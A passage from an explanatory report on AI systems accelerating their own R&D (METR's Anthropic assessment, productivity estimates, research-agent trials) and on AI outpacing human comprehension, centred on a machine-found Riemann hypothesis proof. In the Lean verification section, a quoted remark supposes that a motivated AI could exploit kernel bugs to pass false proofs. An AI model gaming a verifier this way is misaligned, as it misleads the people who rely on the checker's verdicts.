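As the table shows, a large speed-up requires AI to do nearly all the work and to do it much faster than people. Tadepalli similarly finds that runaway progress requires both the share of tasks AI can do and the work it gets from each chip to rise fast enough. In Tadepalli's central estimates, the share of tasks easily passes the threshold of 1, at 3.45, while the work per chip barely passes it, at 1.07. If these estimates are right, a shortage of AI labour is more likely to stop the loop than the steps AI can't do.

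Some improvements also have a natural limit. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, code that already achieves 50% of a chip's possible performance can become at most twice as fast. AI could make such gains very quickly, but the spurt of progress would end when they ran out.

### Training runs, chip factories and power

A large training run can take three months or more. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have made training runs and experiments more efficient, so both could keep getting shorter. However, a laboratory can use each gain only once. If a new method halves the computing that a model needs, the laboratory can train an equally good model in six weeks or a better one in three months.

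According to Chan and colleagues, better hardware usually depends on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. This would slow a self-improvement loop that relies on better chips, but a software loop can run on chips that a company already has.

The more immediate risk is that growth in computing power slows. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) tried to separate the effect of extra computing from that of better algorithms. They estimated that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, although they could judge the effect of computing from only two families of models. They attributed 46% of the growth in time horizons to algorithms. If training computing stopped growing, time horizons would therefore grow about half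 as fast, even if algorithms kept improving at the same rate.

Electricity, money and local opposition could all cause such a slowdown. In the United States, opposition from residents led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Spending can't grow much faster than the economy for long. If companies spent 1% of the world's output on AI hardware and doubled that share every year, they would need more than the world's entire output after seven years. These limits wouldn't stop a self-improvement loop that works through software alone, unless the software improvements depend on larger training runs.

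### Growth in the wider economy

Economists who doubt the singularity often point to growth figures. Robert Gordon argues in his 2016 book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* that digital technology has done less for living standards than earlier inventions such as electricity and the internal combustion engine. He looks at total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't account for. In the United States it grew by nearly 2% a year between 1920 and 1970, but only about a third as fast between 1970 and 2014, even though computers were spreading. This is good evidence against the idea that technology always speeds up growth, but weak evidence about an intelligence explosion, because the computers of that period did very little of the research that improved them.

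The economist William Nordhaus proposed several tests in a 2015 paper, "Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?". If computers could replace other inputs well enough to make growth explode, productivity growth should be speeding up and a rising share of income should go to the owners of capital. Most of the tests were negative. Capital's share had risen, but productivity growth had not accelerated, and Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. These are sensible tests for an economic singularity, but his data predate modern language models, and national statistics would be slow to show a self-improvement loop inside a few companies.

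The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they argue that after each advance, companies still have to build products, and people and institutions have to change how they work. Factories took about 40 years to get much benefit from electricity, because owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work. Early figures for AI fit this view. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which about nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

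AI could progress quickly inside laboratories even if the rest of the economy adopts it slowly, because an AI company can use a new model for its own research long before hospitals or banks do. In one model by Cunningham and colleagues, the loop depends only on abilities that help improve algorithms, so AI research could accelerate while the rest of the economy barely changed. Slow adoption could still weaken the loop by reducing the revenue that pays for chips, though much of the money currently comes from investors betting on future sales.

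### The most useful measurement

In Tadepalli's model, better data on how fast software efficiency improves would do the most to reduce uncertainty about whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration. Knowing that rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%. Acceleration occurred in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Existing estimates of the rate differ by a factor of ten.

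Past trends can't show how much of that improvement would continue without new chips, because researchers and computing power grew together. The most informative measurement would be how much faster software efficiency improves when AI labour increases but the chips for experiments don't. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying the labour and computing power that research teams receive, with AI labour as a cheaper substitute for human labour. A laboratory could give several teams the same chips for experiments, but some of them two, four or eight times as much AI labour. In the example where each doubling of efficiency takes 50% more work than the last, the loop would accelerate only if doubling the AI labour made research more than 50% faster.

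## Are AI systems already speeding up their own development?

AI systems are probably already speeding up their own development, at least at Anthropic. In November 2026 METR, the organisation that measures time horizons, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that most of the speed-up came from AI help. People still direct the work, though. When researchers gave AI agents open-ended research questions to work on alone in mid-2026, the agents wrote papers that expert reviewers rejected outright.

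People often confuse four quantities when discussing this subject: AI's share of the work, output per person, the speed of progress, and autonomy, meaning how well AI does the work without people. Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines of code a day. Now she writes 20 and AI writes 780. AI's share of the code is 97.5%, and her output is eight times as high. But if her laboratory is short of chips for experiments, its models may improve no faster than before. And if the AI needs her to tell it what to write, it writes nothing while she is away.

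### AI's share of the work

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May. The share was in the low single digits when the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. These figures show a large change in who types the code, but they are much weaker evidence of a change in who decides what it should do, because a person can make that decision in one sentence and leave Claude to write a thousand lines.

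In September, Anthropic published a figure that is closer to research, saying that Claude was "leading" 26% of the company's model R&D. Fortune reported this to mean that Claude could complete most of a given task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" under human supervision. "Leading" overstates Claude's role, because a person still chooses the task and writes the prompt. Most of the 26% would therefore count as delegation rather than AI directing research.

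*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's figures that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might come close to full automation by the end of that year. His projection assumes that the remaining tasks are about as easy to hand over as the first ones, but they may well be harder, since people tend to delegate the easiest work first.

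OpenAI announced in September that it had developed an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined work. In July, the company had said that its model GPT-5.6 Sol helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that OpenAI's 81-page technical description of the models doesn't mention this contribution.

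Test results help explain why the companies delegate so much. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to make AI training code run faster. Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times faster, while skilled people typically make it about four times faster, according to DrMBL's *Claude Now Writes 80% of Its Own Code*. Real training runs won't speed up by that much, because developers have already tuned the code for them. Claude's success rate on complex, open-ended coding tasks also rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. An AI judge decided what counted as success, so this result is less reliable than the first.

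### Why eight times the code isn't eight times the research

According to the June report, Anthropic's engineers were each shipping about eight times as much code as before 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out what this might imply for research.

Kwa (2026) assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and half on everything else, such as thinking, planning experiments and talking to colleagues, and that AI helps only with the code. In a standard economic formula, research output is then

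code^0.5 × other work^0.5 = 8^0.5 × 1^0.5 ≈ 2.8.

Eight times the code therefore makes a researcher about 2.8 times as productive. The formula assumes that code can replace other work moderately well, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. More surprisingly, Kwa finds that this assumption hardly affects the result. The table shows his results for other elasticities, all consistent with eight times the code.

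| Elasticity between code and other work | Coding is faster by | Time now spent coding | Researcher is faster by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

If extra code is of little use without more of the other work (the first row), researchers who can code faster will move most of their time to the other work. If their code output still rises eightfold, coding must have become enormously faster, and the time this saves is worth a lot. If code can easily replace the other work (the last row), researchers will spend nearly all their time coding, so a much smaller speed-up is enough to produce the same increase.

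In the extreme case, every project needs code and other work in a fixed ratio. Even if code took no time at all, researchers could at most double the other work, so they could use only twice as much code. An eightfold increase in code rules that case out, as long as researchers spend their time sensibly and the extra code is worth having.

Those two conditions may not hold. AI may use more lines to do the same job. In a 2025 trial, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on real programming tasks, and developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per task when they could use it. Kwa's middle value of 1.83 would cut the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold and the researcher's speed-up to about 2. People also use AI to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa mentions colleagues who built a tool to diagram the dependencies between a project's tasks. If AI code is 1.5 times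 as long as it needs to be and half of it is nearly worthless, useful code has risen only 2.7-fold (8 / (1.5 × 2)), and the researcher is about 1.6 times as fast.

Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, and he notes that others at METR disagree. The estimate could also be too low, because it leaves out any help AI gives with reading, planning or analysis. If AI made the other half of the job just 1.3 times faster, a figure of 2.8 would rise to 3.2.

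Researchers' own estimates are higher, with a median among 130 research staff at Anthropic of about a fourfold increase in output from using AI. But people aren't good at judging this. In the 2025 trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. In a review of an earlier Anthropic staff survey, METR (2026) concluded that the results provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

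Even an accurate estimate of how much AI speeds up researchers would overstate how much it speeds up R&D, which also needs chips. Kwa uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress depends on labour to the power 0.55 and computing power to the power 0.45. If computing power stays the same, researchers who work 2.8 times as fast make R&D 1.8 times as fast (2.8^0.55), and they would have to work 3.5 times as fast to double its speed. This may partly explain why Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI was still well short of doubling the company's overall pace.

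### METR's estimate of the speed of progress

The best evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), conducted at Anthropic's invitation and published on 5 November. METR is a nonprofit that takes no payment from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that staff equivalent to two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks on the assessment, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

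METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score, and included models that Anthropic had not released. It found that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Overall, METR judged the figure to be "around twice", for well-specified tasks only, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

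METR guessed that AI help accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but stressed that this was very uncertain. It thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. On a simple reading of the 80% figure, Anthropic's pace is now 2 times its old level and would be 1.2 times without AI's extra help. AI would then be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (2/1.2), which happens to match the result of Greenblatt's formula for Kwa's central estimate (2.5^0.55 ≈ 1.7).

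*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident the acceleration isn't explained by faster growth in training compute, the obvious alternative. But outsiders can't check this properly. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. METR adds that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations. Readers have the scores behind the factor of 1.9, but must rely on METR's judgement for the 80%.

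If that judgement is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by far more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Suppose that better algorithms and more training compute normally contribute equally to progress. If compute keeps growing at its usual rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the total to double:

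0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.

Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and the experiments don't increase, tripling the rate of discovery takes 3² = 9 times as much labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times, and she raises it to about ten because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times from the newest internal models, several times Kwa's estimate for the spring. Better models could explain some of the difference, but so could the assumptions, since Greenblatt's formula needs only a factor of 3.5 for the same doubling.

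### Other explanations

In a comment on METR's assessment, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suggests an alternative explanation: Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning models as OpenAI, but a year later (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread started in 2024). OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn to work through problems step by step by training with verifiable rewards. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused the speedup. Anthropic's models show no such change in 2024 but do show one of similar size in late 2025.

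This explains the size of the change and why each company seems to have had only one. It also fits METR's view that the acceleration began largely for other reasons. But METR thinks the pace now stays high because of AI help, and it had seen Anthropic's internal figures on reinforcement learning and on the compute used for each stage of training, which nostalgebraist had not. More data will help distinguish the two explanations, because a one-off gain from a new training method should leave progress at a steady new pace or let it slow down, while a strengthening feedback loop should make it speed up again.

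A second alternative is that one unusually good model distorts the trend. Claude Mythos, released in preview in the spring, belongs to a larger class of model than Anthropic's earlier ones. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph and shows that a jump at Mythos, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old pace, also fits the data quite well, which would still be an acceleration, but a smaller one. Mowshowitz thinks the public models alone could support a case for a jump and nothing else, but that the scores of the newer internal models rule this out.

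### Time horizons and pretraining loss

METR also tests the public models of all the leading companies. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. The best now reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks, which are mostly about software.

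The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. Few people attempt each task and some of them fail, so the estimates of how long the tasks take humans are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with this uncertainty included, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours. The trend could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people.

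Like other test scores, time horizons don't show what caused the improvement. Neither does pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. In November, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, tested on code from its own codebase.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the loss data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Because loss is a logarithm, these small drops correspond to percentage drops in the model's uncertainty about the next piece of text. If it is the usual natural logarithm, that uncertainty used to shrink by about 2% a year and now shrinks by about 14%.

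AI help could explain the change, but so could a backlog of human research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up the first stage of training for two years. When it solved the problem in early 2026, it could use two years of accumulated research and a large stock of chips all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research. The timing matches the bend in the curve, and gw reasonably treats this as the default explanation. If it is right, loss should soon fall more slowly again.

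Loss also misses much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve in December and noted that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the stage at which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. At OpenAI, loss broke its trend in 2026, but the indexes that combine benchmark scores did not. METR tentatively explains this mismatch by differences in how much models gain from writing longer outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). For now, OpenAI's loss curve is weak evidence that AI help has doubled the speed of progress there too.

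### Can agents do the research alone?

Kirgis and colleagues tested autonomy with what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an AI agent the central question of a good research paper that was not yet public, then asked the paper's authors to grade the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

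They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. One was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when the tabular data a model receives has changed in character. The agent was Claude Opus 4.8, running in a general-purpose agent program called OpenClaw. For each question it had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, rented chips for experiments and full access to the web.

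The graders gave one paper 2 out of 6 ("reject") and the other 1 out of 6 ("strong reject"). The median prediction beforehand, from twelve collaborators, was a 30% chance of a paper that reviewers would at least weakly accept.

The agents handled the engineering well. They repaired faulty rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, although nine of eleven collaborators had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. Both graders found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early ones. The agents' mistakes were mostly in judgement. They tested their ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked data and gave up on them quickly. On the personas question, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. On the other question, the agent discarded six approaches in the first 14 hours and, with 110 hours left,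 never tried a fundamentally new one. It concluded that no such detector could exist, which the grader called "a huge leap".

AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting again, and they finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. A rerun of the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways but spent all its money in just over two days.

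This is good evidence that these models couldn't do open-ended research alone, but it covers only two questions. The graders knew an AI had written the papers, and the core team includes people known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge. They also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in AI R&D. Stronger models have come out since.

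Later results are similar. In its November tests, METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, who found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a coding agent that chose its own questions and wrote five papers without research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers low on novelty and judged them to be at or near workshop level, which is below a conference's main programme.

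None of this contradicts METR's estimate that progress has doubled. An agent that can run hundreds of experiments but can't tell which ones matter is very useful to a researcher who can. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended research and how much is improving a score that someone has already chosen. The more work is of the second kind, the more AI can speed up development without becoming autonomous.

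### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra explains that the company meets it if overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, or if Anthropic expects it to be. The speedup must also plausibly come from AI doing the R&D rather than from faster growth in chips or other inputs.

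In August, Anthropic said in its public Risk Report that AI had sped up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), it gave a central estimate just below two and described exceeding two as "plausible". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the twofold threshold.

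In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said that it had. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on observations of current ones, so it has not said that its current models have doubled its pace. Cotra reads METR's assessment as showing that they probably have, and thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

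### Is this recursive self-improvement?

AI systems are already speeding up their own development, if any feedback from AI into the next model counts. Claude writes most of the code Anthropic uses to build the next Claude, and this probably speeds up progress a lot. The feedback also seems to be getting stronger. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times in the spring. Cotra adds that as the easy discoveries run out, AI has to contribute more and more just to keep progress at its new speed.

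*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) identifies three links that must hold for the loop to run away: better models have to supply more research labour, more labour has to produce more research even though chips are limited, and more research has to produce better models. METR's findings convinced Davidson that the first link is much stronger than he had thought, but changed his view of the second only slightly. Doubling the pace without running short of chips rules out the most pessimistic views about bottlenecks, but a shortage could still come later. He now considers an intelligence explosion moderately more likely, but still "far from inevitable".

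As of late 2026, AI systems do not meet Anthropic's strict definition of self-improvement, which requires an AI to design and develop its successor fully autonomously. By Anthropic's count in September, Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's R&D, on tasks that people set and supervised.

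## What would it mean for machines to outpace human comprehension?

It could mean five different things, and only some of them had happened by December 2026:

- Pace: results arrive faster than people can read them.
- Length: a result is too long or complex for anyone to follow in practice.
- Closure: a result is beyond human minds in principle, however long they study it.
- Prediction: people can't tell what a smarter agent will do.
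- Opacity: people can't see how a machine reached its answer.

Any of these can be true without the others. A machine that printed a million easy theorems overnight would produce more than its readers could keep up with, though each might take only a minute to understand. A chess program's move takes a second to read, but even a grandmaster may not see why the program chose it.

The popular definition requires only pace. *Fortune*'s phrase "faster than humans can keep up" means that people fall behind, not that they could never understand what happened. Wikipedia's 2026 definition is about losing control, though the word "unpredictable" also involves prediction. Vinge's singularity requires people's models of the world to fail, so prediction and understanding must fail together. None of these definitions requires closure, the boldest of the five claims.

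Machines outpace human comprehension only if people fall behind and stay behind. Suppose the specialists in a field can absorb 50 major results a year and AI produces 100. After three years, they have a backlog of 150 results, which would take them another three years to absorb. If AI-written explanations then let them read twice as fast, the backlog stops growing. Whether people keep up therefore depends on how much AI speeds up explanation as well as discovery.

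### More results than readers

Mathematics is the clearest case so far. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced 722 manuscripts on 6 October 2026, each solving a well-known open problem. The count is uncertain, as *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites *Quanta Magazine* for a figure of 377 results, most of them from a single prompt.

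If one expert needed a month to understand each result, the whole release would take 31 to 60 years of expert work. Several hundred mathematicians could divide the work and finish in a few months. But only a handful of people may know the background to any one paper, and they have other work to do. Even automatic checking fell behind. On 12 November, five weeks after the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard noted that nobody had yet run the strictest tests on many of the results.

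The mathematician Terence Tao had expected something like this. In his August essay *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) described five stages a solution goes through. Someone finds a proof, someone verifies it, and someone writes it up clearly. Other mathematicians then digest and accept it, and eventually it becomes part of the standard theory students learn. AI has greatly sped up the first two stages. If the later ones don't speed up as well, the result is what Tao called "proof indigestion".

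Tao doubts that tools alone can speed up the acceptance of a result, because acceptance depends on other mathematicians using the result in their own work. He also points out that referees were already struggling to keep up with the literature before modern AI. No individual has been able to read all of mathematics for a very long time, but in 2026 the community as a whole fell behind on results it cared about. The claim about pace therefore holds for mathematics, at least for now. It is much less clear whether it holds in fields where each result needs a laboratory experiment or a clinical trial, which limits how fast results can arrive.

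### A proof that nobody has read

The Riemann hypothesis, which the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is about how prime numbers are spread out. It can be stated using a random model in which a whole number x has a probability of 1/ln x of being prime. Under the hypothesis, the actual number of primes up to n differs from the model's prediction by at most about √n, ignoring logarithmic factors. For example, the model predicts about 78,627 primes up to one million, and there are 78,498. The difference is 129, well under √1,000,000 = 1,000.

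On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and came without a paper. Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that this is probably more Lean code than humans have ever written. A version in words is about 60,000 pages long, according to Landymore (2026) in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge had said it was more than 250,000 pages, but later called that figure a joke.

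Reading the code at ten seconds a line would take about 47,000 hours, or 24 years of full-time work. Buzzard told *The Register* that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

Much of that length turned out to be unnecessary. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original's length, and an edition meant to be readable has 300,000 (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). Reading the longer edition at the same ten seconds a line would take about five months of full-time work, and someone who read every line still might not understand the proof.

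So far, mathematicians mostly understand the parts around the hard step. The proof concerns the Riemann zeta function, a function closely tied to the primes. Each of its important zeros, the points where the function equals zero, adds a kind of wave to the count of primes. The hypothesis says that these zeros all lie on one line, which keeps the waves small. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three steps:

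1. Arithmetic provides a ceiling. Over long stretches of the number line, as far out as anyone likes, certain weighted sums over primes never rise much above the square root of x.
2. Analysis shows that a zero to the right of the line would eventually push those sums through the ceiling, so there can't be one.
3. The zeta function has a symmetry that pairs every important zero on the left with one on the right, so there are none on the left either.

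The second and third steps are well understood, and computers have checked them separately, assuming the ceiling holds. The hard part is proving the ceiling. Rubinstein's guide for human readers, a 265-page working draft written with the help of three AI tools, reduces it to thirteen hypotheses but proves none of them outright. On 2 December, Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gave a short derivation of the theorem that also does not derive the key arithmetic bound. Twelve days after the announcement, neither account explained why the ceiling holds.

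One obstacle to understanding the argument is its breadth. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told *Quanta* that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, and that very few people know all of that. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years, since mathematicians "move only at biological speeds".

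Proofs too long for people to check by hand have existed for decades, though. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to work through nearly 2,000 cases and prove that four colours are enough for any flat map. Those cases were mostly routine, whereas the Riemann proof may be full of ideas that nobody has extracted yet. The claim about length is partly met, since nobody can follow the whole proof today, but the proof shrank so much in its first week that the difficulty may not last.

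### Certainty without understanding

Mathematicians could be confident that the Riemann hypothesis is true within a day, long before they understood why. Fermat's Last Theorem is a simpler example of how this works. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy

aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ

when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s with an argument that only specialists can follow. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete formal version, which dozens of AI agents had written in 11 days under the direction of one researcher.

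A formal proof goes down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, as the mathematician Thomas Hales explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). A fairly small program, the kernel, checks the proof one tiny step at a time. If the proof has already established A and that A implies B, the kernel accepts B. It rejects any step that doesn't follow from the rules.

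Someone who wants to rely on Fermat's Last Theorem therefore has to understand what it states and trust the kernel, but she doesn't have to know anything about elliptic curves, which are central to Wiles's argument. She can't learn why the theorem is true from the kernel's verdict, and reading all the steps might not help much either, just as checking that every move in a chess game is legal doesn't reveal either player's plan. She can find an explanation in Wiles's papers and the textbooks based on them, but no such explanation exists yet for the Riemann hypothesis.

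The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks on Alpöge's proof. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools compared the theorem the code proves with the vetted statement. Several different checkers went through the proof itself. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that one of them, nanoda, accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

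The number of checkers matters because any one program may have a bug. Aaronson notes that errors in Lean's kernel have allowed "proofs" that 0 = 1, and that a sufficiently motivated AI could probably exploit such flaws. The communities partly address this with two checkers that have been formally proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false proof. An error now seems very unlikely to get past all of these programs.

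A formal proof can still mislead readers about the written proof that accompanies it. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen which found that OpenAI's Lean proof of a result about fluid flow didn't match the company's written proof. The Lean code could therefore be correct even if the written proof contained a mistake. Alpöge avoided this problem by not releasing a written proof.

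Some philosophers think this kind of certainty misses the point. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that proofs have traditionally been something people could grasp and share. A mathematician who follows a proof doesn't have to take anyone's word for its conclusion. With the Riemann proof, she has to rely on several computer programs, although she can run them herself.

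A proof can be useful even when people don't understand it, so calling it "empty" goes too far. As Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". All of them now hold without the "if", and people can use them without knowing how the new proof works. Where a reliable checker exists, people can know what is true without understanding why. But most decisions that a powerful AI might make, such as how to run a company or what to research next, have no such checker.

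### Are some truths closed to human minds?

The philosopher Colin McGinn gave the best-known argument for cognitive closure in a 1989 paper, "Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?". A mind is cognitively closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to understand that theory. A monkey, for example, can't grasp what an electron is, and more time or better teaching wouldn't help. Since human brains are also products of evolution, McGinn thought it likely that some truths are closed to people too, and he suggested that the link between the brain and consciousness is one of them.

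The physicist David Deutsch argues in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity* that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be explained. A universal computer can carry out any computation, given enough memory and time, and Deutsch thinks human thought has a similar universality. If so, people using writing, computers and other tools could eventually understand anything that a faster mind with a bigger memory could. In his view, claiming that part of the world is forever inexplicable to us is no better than appealing to the supernatural.

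Deutsch has a good answer to the comparison with monkeys, since monkeys have nothing like writing or mathematics to extend their thinking. But carrying out a computation isn't the same as understanding it. In principle, a patient person with enough paper could check all 1,484,729 formal declarations that the original Riemann proof depends on and still not know why the hypothesis is true. Deutsch could reply that understanding is itself a computation, which a person with enough added memory could perform. If that memory had to become part of her mind, though, the result might not count as human comprehension and would be closer to Kurzweil's merger of people and machines.

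Yampolskiy argued for a more modest limit in two 2019 papers, claiming that advanced AI must be partly unpredictable, unexplainable and incomprehensible. A completely accurate explanation of a large model's decision would have to include everything that affected it, which is too much for a person to take in. Reading the parameters of a 100-billion-parameter model at one per second would take about 3,200 years. A shorter explanation leaves things out, so it is inaccurate.

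Yampolskiy's conclusion follows if an explanation has to be completely accurate, but that is a very high standard. Mechanics understand car engines well without tracking every molecule, because most of that detail doesn't matter. His argument is strong where small details do matter, for instance if a simplified explanation leaves out the one case in which a model behaves badly. Even then, the argument is about how long a full explanation would be, not whether human minds are capable of grasping the ideas in it.

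Mathematical logic supports a similar limit. Some short statements have only enormously long proofs, and no formula that a computer could calculate gives an upper limit on how long a statement's proof might need to be. With such a formula, a computer could settle whether any statement has a proof by trying every proof up to that length, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this for all of mathematics. Some theorems are therefore out of reach in practice for both people and machines. Deutsch's condition "given enough time" covers them, but proving them could take longer than the age of the universe.

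### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

A chess experiment offers some evidence on whether people can learn from a machine that outplays them. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for new chess concepts inside AlphaZero, a program that learned the game by playing against itself. They compared patterns of activity in its neural network for the continuations it selected and for worse ones, and looked for features that separated the two. They kept a concept only if it seemed new to human chess and if a weaker version of the program could learn it from example positions.

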